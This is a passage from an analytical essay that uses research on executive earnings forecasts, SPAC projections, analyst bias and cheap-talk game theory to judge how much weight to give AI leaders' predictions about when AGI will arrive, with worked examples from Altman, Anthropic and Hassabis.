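The first measure uses share options, which let an executive buy the company's shares at a fixed price. Chief executives' salaries and reputations already depend on the company, so cautious ones usually cash in their options once they are worth a good deal. Hribar and Yang classed chief executives as overconfident if, at least twice, they held on to options they could have cashed in when the share price was on average 67% or more above the fixed price. For the second measure, they counted how often articles in eight publications described each chief executive as confident or optimistic, subtracted descriptions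 such as "cautious" or "conservative", and divided the result by the number of articles that mentioned the person.

The options sample contained 28,211 forecasts of annual earnings from 2001 to 2010. Companies missed 42% of them, meaning that earnings were below the forecast or, if it was a range, below its lowest figure. That is a high rate, given that most of the forecasts were ranges. By the options measure, overconfident chief executives had about 20% higher odds of missing a forecast, a difference of only about four percentage points. Their ranges were also narrower, by about 15% of the average width. The press measure gave results in the same direction, but with weaker statistical support.

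Where Hribar and Yang could apply both measures to the same people, 15% of cases counted as overconfident on both. That is almost exactly what one would expect if the measures were unrelated, so at least one of them must measure overconfidence poorly. A chief executive might also keep stock options because of inside knowledge that the company will do well. Hribar and Yang reply that such people should then make less biased forecasts than others, but those in the study made more biased ones. Even so, the study gives listeners little reason to think they can spot an unreliable forecaster from a confident manner.

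### Forecasts shaped for an audience

Investors tend to punish a company that earns less than expected, so its executives have reason to want low expectations when they announce results. Earlier in the year, high expectations can help support the share price. Companies can get both benefits if expectations start high and then fall just before the announcement.

Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, examined earnings forecasts for American companies from 1984 to 2001, made by analysts who study companies for investors. The typical forecast was too high at the start of the year and fell as the earnings announcement approached. In the 1980s it was still slightly too high at the end. During the 1990s it began to drop below the true figure in the last two or three months, so the typical company beat it by about a cent per share.

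Executives had more to gain from this in the 1990s because companies were paying them more in share options, and a 1991 rule change let them sell shares immediately after using an option. Many companies also let insiders trade only in a short period after results came out, so a high share price in those weeks was especially valuable to them. Analysts' forecasts went from too high to too low within a quarter 27% of the time at companies where insiders went on to sell more shares than they bought, and 21% of the time at other companies.

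The researchers could not see what executives told analysts, so they inferred the guidance from its apparent effects. Feng and McVay (2010) add some support, finding that analysts who wanted to please a company's managers gave the managers' short-term guidance too much weight while remaining optimistic about the long term. But analysts may be optimistic about the long term without encouragement from executives, for example because they choose to cover companies they like. The evidence that executives talk down the next result is therefore stronger than the evidence that they talk up distant ones.

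Companies have an incentive to issue optimistic forecasts just before selling new shares, since a higher share price brings in more money. *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (Lang and Lundholm, 2000) found that companies released much more information starting six months before an offering, especially the kinds over which they had the most discretion. The increase tended to be largest where existing shareholders were also selling. But companies did not make more frequent use of forward-looking statements, which American securities law expressly discourages before an offering.

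*Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) cites earlier research that found companies' earnings forecasts before raising money were unbiased because the threat of lawsuits was severe. This gives reason to expect more publicity, but not necessarily bolder predictions, when a company such as Anthropic prepares to sell shares.

Rogers and Stocken studied when executives bias their forecasts. They reasoned that a biased forecast is safer to make when nobody can tell it from an honest mistake. A forecast that turns out far too high looks suspicious if the company's earnings are steady, but it could be bad luck if they swing unpredictably. They therefore measured how hard each company's earnings were to predict and compared this with the errors in its forecasts.

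Where bias was hard to detect, companies in financial distress made more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones, presumably to convince investors that the current managers could rescue the company. Companies in industries with few competitors made more pessimistic forecasts than others, presumably because news of high profits attracts new rivals. In the version they published in 2005, Rogers and Stocken also examined the risk of lawsuits and executives' own share trading, and reached the same general result, that incentives determine the direction of the bias and executives bias their forecasts more when the bias is harder to detect.

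### Forecasts about new technology

Earnings forecasts mostly concern businesses that already exist. A closer parallel to an AGI forecast is a young company's forecast for a product it has barely begun to sell. In the United States, companies rarely publish such forecasts in an ordinary stock market listing, but many did when they merged with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC is a shell company that raises money from investors and then takes a private business public by merging with it. Until recently, these mergers gave companies more legal protection for their projections than an ordinary listing did.

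*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) examined two decades of SPAC mergers. In 80% of them, the company published at least one financial projection, and the average projection extended almost four years ahead. Companies had met only 35% of the revenue forecasts that were old enough to check. According to the paper's online appendix, companies met 42% of 102 forecasts for one year ahead, but only 21% of 39 forecasts for two years ahead.

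The median error in the one-year forecasts was close to zero as a share of the company's assets, but 16% of forecasts missed by more than a fifth of those assets. The longer projections were far less realistic. On average, the companies projected revenue growth of 116% a year, while companies that had recently listed in the ordinary way had achieved 41%. To meet the average five-year projection, a company would have had to grow faster than about 97% of those newly listed companies.

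Everyone arranging the deal had a reason to be optimistic. The shell company's sponsors needed shareholders to approve the merger, and the private company could get a higher price if its prospects looked better (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?*, 2021). The companies' later behavior suggests that these incentives mattered. Before the merger, they had been willing to predict four years of revenue. In the year after it, only 38% gave any forecast, and those forecasts looked only about seven months ahead on average. In January 2024, American regulators increased companies' legal exposure for these projections (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers*, 2026).

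Technology companies also give release dates for "vaporware", products that arrive late or never. Microsoft announced Windows in November 1983 and planned to release it the following year, but didn't ship it until November 1985. Such delays are often honest mistakes, because programmers find it hard to predict how long new software will take. But *Truth or Consequences* (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001) argues that some software companies deliberately announce products too early to discourage rivals from developing similar ones. Outsiders can't easily tell from a missed date alone whether the company made an honest mistake or meant to mislead its rivals.

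Self-driving cars are probably the most instructive case for AGI, because companies were trying to build a machine that could replace a person across a wide range of situations. Elon Musk's forecasts are the most famous, but more conventional companies were also too optimistic. In 2016, Ford said it would mass-produce a car with no steering wheel or pedals for ride services by 2021. In 2022, it gave up on Argo AI, the company it was relying on for the technology. General Motors planned to put cars without steering wheels into service in 2019, and stopped funding its robotaxi business in 2024.

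Driverless cars did arrive, but on a much smaller scale than these companies had predicted. Waymo, which began as a Google project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. A forecast of driverless taxis in most cities by 2020 would have been badly wrong, even though one American city had them. Much of the remaining work was to make the cars handle rare situations, such as unusual roadworks or a person behaving strangely, and to prove that they could do so safely.

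Some industries have done much better. For decades, semiconductor companies published shared roadmaps of how small the components on a chip would become and when. The 1994 American roadmap projected chips with 0.18-micrometre features in 2001, and manufacturers were producing them by 1999. The industry had a long trend to extrapolate and a quantity that everyone measured in roughly the same way. The roadmap was also partly self-fulfilling, because equipment makers and chip makers could invest with the same date in mind.

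Even this industry was wrong when a trend ran into a physical limit. Its 2001 roadmap projected that processors would run at more than 10 gigahertz by about 2010, but speeds had stalled at around 4 gigahertz by the mid-2000s because faster chips produced too much heat. Engineers who knew the technology extremely well were right that components would keep shrinking, but they were wrong about speed, which had seemed just as dependable a trend.

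### How far these findings apply to AGI

Earnings have a fixed definition and are audited, and forecasts of them can usually be checked within a year. None of this is true of AGI, so some of the findings are more worrying when applied to AI leaders, and others are almost irrelevant.

Rogers and Stocken found that executives bias their earnings forecasts when earnings are hard to predict, even though a published figure will soon test those forecasts. An AI leader who names a date for AGI may never face an agreed result. Hribar and Yang left out forecasts without numbers because they had no objective way to judge them, and Rogers and Stocken used only single figures and ranges for similar reasons. Altman's remark that AGI was "very close" would have been excluded from both studies. The research therefore probably understates how much room AI leaders have to shade their statements, though it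 cannot show whether they do so.

The walk-down matters much less, because it depends on a scheduled announcement and on an audience that rewards a company for narrowly beating a specific number. If AI leaders did the same, they would play down AGI as they approached it, so that its arrival would be a pleasant surprise. Hassabis and Altman instead gave shorter timelines in 2026 than they had in 2025. The walk-down could still affect narrower claims, such as how well a model will score on a test next month.

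The research on miscalibration probably applies even more strongly to AI leaders. Finance chiefs repeatedly answered the same clear question and learned the answer a year later, yet they barely widened their ranges. AI leaders get much less feedback about AGI, so they have even less chance to learn how uncertain they should be. They may also be more confident to begin with. Ben-David and colleagues describe a theory in which overconfident managers take large risks, some lose their jobs, and the lucky ones rise to the top. People who founded companies to build AGI when most researchers thought it was distant took a very large risk.

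How much later than forecast AGI is likely to arrive depends largely on whether building it is more like making smaller chips or making driverless cars. Some of AI leaders' predictions resemble chip roadmaps, because they can extrapolate trends in computing power or in the length of programming tasks that models complete. These trends have recently been a better guide than many sceptics expected, and the chip industry's record is a reason to take companies' forecasts of this sort seriously. But AGI also has to handle the unusual and poorly defined parts of most jobs. That is closer to the problem that delayed driverless cars, whose impressive early performance made the remaining work look smaller than it was.

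The comparison with driverless cars may still be too pessimistic. A driverless car has to be safe on public roads before it is useful, while an AI company can use an unreliable system internally and have staff check its work. More importantly, AI companies already use their models to speed up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, whereas carmakers could not use unfinished cars to design better ones. AI companies could therefore solve their remaining problems faster than carmakers did. But if the models mostly help with work whose results are easy to check, the delays could be much more like those for driverless cars.

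## How do investors discount optimistic statements, and do they get it right?

Because the bias in executives' forecasts is partly predictable, listeners could in principle correct for it. Investors have good reason to try, since they can lose money by believing a forecast too much or too little. Researchers can use share prices to estimate how much investors believed a forecast and then check whether they were right.

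### Reading belief from a share price

The usual method is the event study, which uses a company's share price to measure how a piece of news changes its value. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) explains that the method assumes rational investors build the effects of news into the price immediately. Researchers first estimate how the shares would have moved without the news, for example from the shares of companies of similar size. They call the rest of the movement the abnormal return and compare it with the size of the surprise, which is the gap between the company's forecast and analysts' expectations.

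Suppose analysts expect a company to earn 5 cents a share and the company forecasts 10. Investors who fully believe the forecast will now expect 10 cents, while sceptical investors might expect only 7, so the price will rise less. Investors can tell whether the sceptics were right only once the company reports its earnings. If it earns 7 cents, the discount was correct. If it earns 10, the price should rise again, as *Management Forecast Credibility and Underreaction to News* (Ng, Tuna and Verdi, 2013) points out with this example.

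Ng and colleagues applied this reasoning to 23,822 earnings forecasts by American companies from 1996 to 2008. They sorted the forecasts into five groups, from the worst surprises to the best, and measured abnormal returns in the three days around each forecast and the three months after.

| Group of forecasts | Average surprise, as % of share price | Return over three days | Return over next three months |
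|---|---|---|---|
| Worst news | −2.22 | −10.9% | −1.0% |
| Bad news | −0.40 | −7.3% | +0.6% |
| Slightly bad news | −0.09 | −3.0% | −0.2% |
| Almost no news | +0.02 | +0.1% | +0.4% |
| Best news | +0.48 | +3.8% | +3.7% |

Bad news (an average surprise of −0.40) moved prices by 7.3%, about twice the 3.8% for good news of similar size (+0.48). Over the next three months, prices rose by almost as much again after the best news, but showed no statistically reliable movement in the other groups. So investors seem to have accepted bad news at once, but initially believed only about half of the good news.

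### Whether bad news deserves more trust

Executives usually want investors to think well of their company, so one whose forecast lowers expectations seems to have little reason to lie. Rogers and Stocken tested whether investors were right to trust such forecasts more. They predicted the error in each of 955 annual earnings forecasts from 1996 to 2000, using facts about the company such as its financial health and how hard its earnings were to forecast. They then checked whether share prices responded less to forecasts that were likely to be too optimistic.

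Prices did respond less to good news, and they showed no sign over the next thirty trading days that investors had misjudged the bias. But investors initially took bad news at face value, even though it was no less biased. Bad-news forecasts were too high by an average of 1.8% of the share price and good-news forecasts by 1.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Many companies had apparently admitted that earnings would disappoint but understated by how much. Prices corrected for this only in the following weeks.

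Rogers and Stocken estimated the bias using results from the whole period, which investors did not have at the time. Investors' success with good news is therefore more impressive, and their failure with bad news is more understandable.

Investors might also react strongly to bad news because they distrust the company. A study reported in Accounting Today's *Pessimistic forecasts leave bad taste* concluded that investors mark shares down sharply because they suspect the truth is even worse than the company admits. Rogers and Stocken's results count against this, since prices did not initially fall further at the companies most likely to be understating their problems. But investors could still suspect every company equally, which that test would not detect.

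### Checkable detail and a track record

Good news is more persuasive when a company adds something that investors can check. Hutton, Miller and Skinner (2003), in *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts*, divided the comments that accompany earnings forecasts into "soft talk", such as saying that customers are excited about a new product, and verifiable statements about the future, such as a forecast of $200 million in sales. Bad-news forecasts were informative to investors with or without verifiable statements, but good-news forecasts were informative only with them. Companies used soft talk about equally often for good and bad news, but were more likely to add verifiable statements to good news.

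Companies chose whether to provide details, so the study cannot show that the details themselves persuaded anyone. Companies with solid grounds for optimism may have found details easier to provide. This matters little to a listener, because in both cases the details are a sign that the news is real. But they are a good sign only if false details would get the company into trouble later. That is true of a sales forecast, because the company will soon publish its actual sales, but not of a long description of a future machine, unless somebody will eventually compare the machine with the description.

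A good forecasting record also adds credibility. According to Rogers and Stocken's summary of a 1996 study by Williams, analysts gave more weight to good-news forecasts from managers whose earlier forecasts had been useful, but the managers' records made no difference to how analysts treated bad news. Ng and colleagues found a similar effect in share prices. The gap between three-day reactions to the best and worst news was about 14 percentage points overall, and about 3 points wider for companies with the most accurate records than for those with the least accurate.

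But an inaccurate forecaster can still be useful if the errors are consistent. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2016) describes a study that illustrates this with two managers. The first regularly forecasts earnings 3 cents too low, so when this manager forecasts 48 cents a share, investors can expect 51. The second manager's errors follow no clear pattern, so investors can only give the forecast less weight. Among chief executives who had made forecasts for at least six quarters, those with more consistent errors had more influence on share prices and on analysts.

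Rogers and Stocken cite a model by Fischer and Verrecchia in which investors who know exactly what a manager wants can subtract the bias and lose no information. The manager still has to exaggerate, because investors will discount the statement either way. If investors are unsure what the manager wants, they react less to everything the manager says, and some real information is lost. People listening to an AI leader are closer to this second case, because the leader may be addressing investors, recruits, rivals and regulators at once.

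### Listeners who discount too little

Professional investors are much better than amateurs at allowing for a speaker's motives. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, studied how investors responded to stock analysts' recommendations. Analysts' employers earn commissions when clients trade, which favors recommendations to buy, since these can appeal to anyone, while recommendations to sell mostly concern people who already own the shares. Some analysts also have a conflict of interest because their bank helps the recommended company sell its shares or bonds. Fewer than 5% of the recommendations were to sell.

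The researchers treated trades below $20,000 as coming from individuals and trades above $50,000 as coming from institutions. They then looked at whether buyers or sellers were in more of a hurry to trade after each recommendation.

| Recommendation from an analyst without the extra conflict | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Bought |
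| Hold | Sold | No clear reaction |
| Sell | Sold | Sold |

Large traders in effect moved each positive or neutral recommendation down by one step, while small traders took it literally. When the analyst had the extra conflict, large traders discounted positive recommendations further, but small traders did not. Over a year, a portfolio that literally followed the advice of analysts with the extra conflict did about 18% worse than expected given the market's performance, compared with 4.5% worse for one that followed other analysts.

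Small traders may not have known which analysts had the extra conflict, which takes some effort to find out. But this does not explain why they also took the other analysts literally, when anyone could see that analysts almost never said "sell". Some brokerage firms never helped companies sell securities, so their independence was easy to recognise. Their recommendations were the least biased, yet small traders did not respond to them.

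Analysts with the extra conflict inflated their recommendations even more when they competed with more analysts covering the same company. So when several AI leaders predict early AGI, competition between them has not necessarily kept their predictions honest.

The recommendations still contained some information, because "buy" meant something different from "strong buy" even though it was a poor guide if taken literally. An investor who bought only on "strong buy" and sold on everything below it would have done much better, though still about 4% worse than expected when following analysts with the extra conflict.

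Analysts may also be sincerely too optimistic, and comparing what they tell different audiences is one way to tell. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) reasons that sincere optimists will be too positive in both their recommendations and their earnings forecasts. Analysts with a strategic motive will inflate the recommendations, which small investors follow, and be more careful with the forecasts, which professionals watch. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) reviews earlier research that found analysts give the public overly optimistic advice while providing useful information to a small circle of fund managers.

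Listeners can make the same comparison for an AI company. Anthropic used firmer wording on its website than in its submission to the White House, which looks like the strategic pattern. But the submission also contained an unhedged prediction, as it might if the company sincerely expected powerful AI. One pair of documents is too little evidence to tell whether Anthropic was being strategic or sincere.

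### Listeners who discount too much

Investors can also be too sceptical. Ng and colleagues found that share prices kept rising for three months after the forecasts with the best news, which means that investors had initially discounted those forecasts too much. Ng and colleagues then examined whether this happened more often with forecasts that seemed less credible.

One study compared companies by the accuracy of their past forecasts. After investors' first reaction, shares of companies that forecast good news continued to outperform shares of those that forecast bad news. Over three months, this gap grew by 4.6 percentage points among companies with the worst records, but by only 1.6 points among those with the best. Investors were right that an inaccurate record made a forecast less reliable, but they discounted such forecasts too much.

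Much of the delayed movement came when companies published their results, apparently because investors had been waiting for proof. In the three days around the publication of the results that a forecast had predicted, the gap grew at about ten times its average rate for the year.

This evidence is weaker for long-range forecasts. When Ng and colleagues looked only at annual forecasts, the difference between companies with good and bad records was no longer statistically reliable, though two other measures of credibility still gave the expected result. AGI forecasts extend years ahead, so we can't assume that listeners over-discount them by a similar amount.

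These findings are compatible with Rogers and Stocken's, in which investors corrected accurately for bias in good news. Rogers and Stocken tested whether investors could tell which companies exaggerated more, and investors could be good at this while still being too sceptical of good news in general.

### Four tests for a statement about AGI

The research on investors suggests four questions that help a listener estimate the likelihood ratio of an AI leader's statement:

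- Does it run against the speaker's interest?
- Does it come with detail that others can check?
- Has the speaker been accurate before, or at least wrong in a consistent way?
- Could others expose a false statement while it still matters to the speaker and the audience?

Rogers and Stocken found that executives bias their forecasts more when the bias is hard to detect. They also cite a model by Stocken in which a manager almost always tells the truth about private information, even though nobody can verify it at the time. The manager does this only if later results are a good enough check on the manager's statements, the manager cares enough about the future, and listeners judge the record over a long enough period.

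The table applies the questions to Sam Altman's podcast remark of July 2026 and to the forecast on Anthropic's website in March 2025.

| Test | Altman: AGI is very close | Anthropic: powerful AI by early 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Against the speaker's interest? | No. It makes OpenAI more attractive to investors and recruits. | No. It does the same for Anthropic, and gives officials a reason to act on its advice. |
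| Checkable detail? | Almost none. It gives no date and no way to tell where the threshold is. | A good deal. It gives a period of a few months, and Anthropic has described the abilities it means, though some terms are unclear. |
| Accurate before? | Mixed. Altman was right that AI would produce new insights in 2026, but early about agents changing companies' output. | Mixed. Amodei was right about AI conversation, but the prediction about code came true late on most readings. |
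| Exposed in time? | No. "Very close" could remain defensible for years. | Partly. Observers can judge it by mid-2027, unless the system is secret, but officials had to respond long before that. |

Altman's statement does badly on three tests and has only a mixed record to support it. The head of a company trying to build AGI could easily say the same thing whether AGI was one year away or ten, so a listener should barely change their mind. In August, Altman added a date when he spoke of an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. The date helps, but outsiders still need to know what would count as AGI and whether they would be allowed to see the system.

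Anthropic's statement is better evidence, mainly because it is detailed. The detail doesn't make the forecast more likely to be true, since each extra ability it describes is another way for it to fail, but that also means a company with no real grounds for the forecast would be taking a risk by publishing it. The detail also let Redwood Research work out what should happen along the way, so outsiders could begin to learn from the forecast a year before its deadline. A careful listener in 2025 could have given it noticeably more weight than a vague claim that AGI was near and still thought it much less likely than Anthropic did.

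The question about the speaker's interest is often the hardest to answer, because even a long timeline can serve the speaker. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis placed AGI two to three years away. He might seem especially credible because his estimate implied that Google DeepMind had not yet built AGI, which is about as close as an AI leader comes to giving bad news. But it also implied that OpenAI had not built it, whatever Greg Brockman believed. Gloomy forecasts from companies with few competitors can similarly serve the companies that make them.

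### Why share prices cannot settle the question for AGI

An event study of AGI statements would need a share price that depended mainly on when AGI arrives, and none exists. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earns most of its money from advertising. A chip maker's shares can rise because customers want more computing power, whether or not anyone builds AGI. Investors might also believe AGI will arrive early but expect competition or government control to take away most of the profit, so even a statement that convinced them could leave the price unchanged. Interest rates may be a better measure of beliefs about AGI, but they also respond to many other things.

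AI leaders also tend to make their boldest claims alongside other news. Ng and colleagues excluded any forecast that a company issued within three days of announcing earnings, because they could not be sure which news had moved the price. Brockman's remark has the same problem, since it came at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. It is also unclear how to measure how much a leader's timeline surprises investors. For earnings, researchers can subtract the analysts' average forecast from the company's, but investors have no agreed date for AGI to compare with a leader's, and leaders do not all mean the same thing by the term.

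Most people who hear these statements are not professional investors. They include students choosing a degree, workers wondering whether to retrain, and officials drafting laws. Malmendier and Shanthikumar suggest that institutions discount well partly because they specialise, get frequent feedback and lose clients if they keep making mistakes. A student who picks a career because of an AGI forecast makes that choice perhaps once and may not learn for ten years whether it was a mistake. Non-professionals are more like the small traders who took "buy" literally, although some may have heard so much hype that they now ignore every forecast.

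Mistakes also have different consequences for investors and governments. An investor who waited for results before believing good news missed a gain of a few per cent and could try again next quarter. A government that waits for AGI to exist before believing any forecast of it will have no time left to prepare, but if it acts on every early date, it may spend years on rules for systems that do not yet exist.

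## Which way do AI leaders' incentives push, and can talk that costs nothing still inform?

Investors and officials could discount a forecast more accurately if they knew what the speaker wanted them to believe. This is not always obvious with AI leaders, because predicting early AGI helps them with some people and hurts them with others.

### Reasons to name an early date

Money gives AI leaders the clearest reason to predict that AGI will come soon. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's last round brought in $122 billion at a valuation of about $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An investor who expects AGI soon should pay more for a share of the company that might build it, and has a reason to invest now. Anthropic gave investors a reason to act early in a 2023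 pitch, arguing that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The pressure continues after the money is spent. Companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off", the German AI researcher Kristian Kersting said in Barfield's (2025) *Startups and academics clash*.

Rivalry adds to these incentives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, points out that a company may invest heavily without believing that AGI is near, because falling behind a competitor that got there first would be catastrophic. The head of such a company also has a reason to sound as close to AGI as competitors do.

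Predicting an early date for AGI probably helps companies recruit, though the evidence is indirect. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work at the companies using them. That suggests early dates would appeal to these people, but not that leaders choose their dates to attract recruits.

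Predicting that AGI will arrive soon can also help a leader sell products. Altman co-founded Worldcoin, which offers people a digital identity and a financial network for "the age of AI". People have more reason to sign up if they expect that age soon.

The evidence on policy is more direct. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how OpenAI opposed particular regulations, such as rules on using copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt the United States in a race with China to build AGI. This argument only works if AGI is close enough for a few years' delay to matter.

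Warnings of danger are harder to interpret. Kersting thinks they are partly a strategy to tell the public that a company's technology is so dangerous that only the company can be trusted to run it. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model because hackers could have used it to find flaws in software, and the press soon discussed the effect on its planned share offering, as in Nolan's (2026) *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*. The $65 billion came seven weeks later. But Anthropic also gave up sales by restricting the model, which makes this warning more credible than one that cost nothing.

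### Reasons to name a late date

A leader who says AGI is two years away invites regulation and public fear. This gives leaders a reason to name later dates, but there is little sign that they do. Altman instead reassures people by keeping the date and playing down the consequences. He has said that after someone builds AGI, "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", only with faster growth.

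Leaders also have a reputation to protect, because investors give more weight to executives whose past forecasts were accurate. A missed date should therefore make the next one less persuasive. The penalty may be small for someone famous enough. Elon Musk has missed dates for self-driving cars and for superhuman AI, yet The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he was preparing one of the largest share sales ever, for a company worth $1.25 trillion. Most of that company's business is rockets and satellites, so this is only weak evidence that investors forgive bad forecasts about AI.

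Finally, the threat of shareholder lawsuits encourages careful wording in legal documents but has less effect on what a leader says on a podcast.

The pressures towards early dates are therefore better documented, and most leaders probably gain on balance when people expect AGI sooner. The opposing pressures may still limit how much they want to exaggerate.

### Do the dates follow the money?

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) builds these pressures into a general theory. Ordinary hype about a product fades when the product disappoints, but "deep hype" is about a promise so large and distant that nobody can check it, so it can attract money for much longer. Vagueness helps, because a company can redefine a general-purpose technology after a setback, while a drug such as insulin either works or does not. On this account, AGI has to seem near enough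 that investors hurry and regulators hold back, but far enough away that nobody has to deliver it yet.

Belsunces Gonçalves also claims that leaders' shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles", competition and the need to stay ahead, but cites no source and gives no data on funding. The evidence offered that timelines shift is mainly five statements by four people. They are Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of 2028, Altman's remark in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, Amodei's essay of October 2024, Altman's blog post of January 2025, and Hassabis's statement in June 2025 that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030.

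These statements show that leaders disagree and are talking about different things, but not that anyone's date moved with a funding round. Only Altman appears twice, and his two statements can't be compared because one is about superintelligence and the other has no date. Legg's estimate has not moved.

A proper test would compare one speaker's forecasts, using one definition of AGI, before and after each funding round. That would be difficult because the companies raise money so often. Anthropic closed rounds in February and May 2026, so anything Amodei said in between was within about two months of one of them. Technical progress also complicates the test because it both attracts investors and shortens honest forecasts. Altman's confident post of January 2025 came about three months before OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, which fits the funding explanation. But it also came weeks after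 OpenAI announced o3, which did far better on very hard mathematics problems than any earlier model.

If leaders' AGI dates followed a funding cycle, they should get later again once the companies had raised the money. Altman's and Hassabis's dates both moved closer between 2025 and 2026, which looks more like a trend than a cycle.

The theory is also too flexible to help a listener much. Belsunces Gonçalves treats both promises and warnings as hype, and sees the impression that AGI is both near and far as part of how the hype works. If leaders would say all these things whether or not AGI was close, a listener can't use the theory to tell whether it is. The theory is more useful for explaining why companies benefit from leaving AGI undefined.

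### What a biased speaker can still convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the speaker nothing, commits the speaker to nothing and cannot be checked when it is made. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain why such talk can be informative even when the speaker is biased, using the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability when the employer does not.

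If Sally would be bored in an easy job and overwhelmed in a hard one, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so the employer can believe her. If she wants the hard job regardless of her ability because it pays better, she will always claim she can do it, and the employer learns nothing from her claim. But she may want the employer to overestimate her only somewhat, since too much exaggeration would get her a job she cannot do.

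In this last case, the employer cannot just subtract a standard amount from Sally's claim, because she would add the same amount to it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a vague claim can still be credible when a precise one cannot. If Sally can only choose between "low" and "high", the available lie may be bigger than she wants, so she may tell the truth.

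The same reasoning can apply to an AI leader. Suppose the leader's private evidence is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A 0 means AGI looks very distant, and a 1 means it looks imminent. The leader wants listeners to believe a number higher than the truth by *b*, and everyone knows *b*.

Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the leader can say either "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". Listeners who believe the statement will guess the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the truth is 0.2, the leader wants them to guess 0.3. A guess of 0.15 misses that by 0.15 and a guess of 0.65 misses it by 0.35, so the leader truthfully says "below 0.3". If the truth is exactly 0.3, the leader wants them to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses. Above that point, the leader prefers to say "above 0.3", which is also true.

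The dividing line has to be at 0.3 because that is where the leader is indifferent. If the line is at *x*, listeners will guess *x*/2 or (1 + *x*)/2. A leader whose evidence is exactly at the line wants them to guess *x* + *b*, and is indifferent only if this is halfway between the two guesses:

*x* + *b* = *x*/2 + 1/4, so *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

As *b* grows, the line moves down, reaching zero at 0.25. At or above that value, no statement is credible, because even a leader who thought AGI extremely distant would do at least as well by saying what everyone else says. Smaller biases allow more detail, and Dean's (2017) lecture slides, *Cheap Talk*, show that a speaker can credibly distinguish three ranges if *b* is below 1/12. The table's last column gives the reduction in listeners' average squared error compared with hearing nothing.

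| Bias *b* | Most detailed credible statement | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact number | 100% |
| 0.05 | Below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | Below or above 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | Below or above 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing | 0% |

With a bias of 0.1, a single vague statement therefore removes more than half of the error. The statement the leader would rather not make is also more informative. "Below 0.3" moves listeners' estimate from 0.5 to 0.15, while "above 0.3" moves it only to 0.65. Share prices similarly react more strongly to bad news than to good. By the same logic, a leader who says AGI is further off than people think should change listeners' minds more than one who says it is near, provided the leader wants people to expect it early.

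Whether real leaders' statements convey anything depends on how much the leaders want to exaggerate. If they want everyone to expect AGI as soon as possible, regardless of the evidence, their statements carry no information, like those of the Sally who always wants the hard job. If they want people to expect it only somewhat earlier than the evidence suggests, their statements carry some information. So even when the fear of regulation, lawsuits and embarrassment does not lead them to give later dates, it keeps their bias small enough for early dates to be informative.

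The model also assumes that listeners know the size of the bias, which nobody does for AI leaders. And it covers only how much of a leader's knowledge reaches listeners. If the evidence a leader relies on is misleading, even a perfectly honest leader will pass the mistake on.

Some AI leaders may be able to convey information even if they always want people to be excited. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a seller with two products who wants the customer to buy either one. The customer should ignore general praise but can believe the seller about which product is better, because the seller has no reason to favour either. In Wolitzky's example, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the customer benefits too. Similarly, an AI leader may be more believable about which abilities will come first than about how soon they will all arrive. The leader's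 ranking is less believable if the company sells one of those abilities, as Anthropic does with its coding tool.

### What happens when people play the game

Real speakers are more honest than the theory predicts. In Minozzi and Woon's *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (2025), 74 people, mostly students, played a version for money. The sender saw a secret number between −100 and 100 and sent a message to the receiver, who then chose a number. Receivers earned more the closer they got to the secret number, while senders earned the most when the receiver's choice was too high by 80 in half the rounds and by 40 in the others. These gaps correspond to biases of 0.4 and 0.2 in the table, so the theory predicts that messages in the 80-point rounds would be uninformative.

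Senders exaggerated, but receivers still learned from them. The correlation between the secret number and the receiver's choice was 0.64 when senders could write whatever they liked and 0.47 when they could only send a number. The gain was modest. Receivers who got written messages were wrong by 39 on average, compared with about 50 if they had ignored every message and always chosen zero. As the theory predicts, receivers did better when the conflict of interest was smaller.

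Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* also reports more honesty than theory predicts. But students playing for about $20 have less to gain from lying than a chief executive raising $65 billion, and much less practice at persuading people. Competition may also make senders less honest. In Minozzi and Woon's (2016) *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two senders with their own interests addressed the same receiver and exaggerated more and more until communication broke down. AI leaders are in a similar position whenever a rival names an earlier date.

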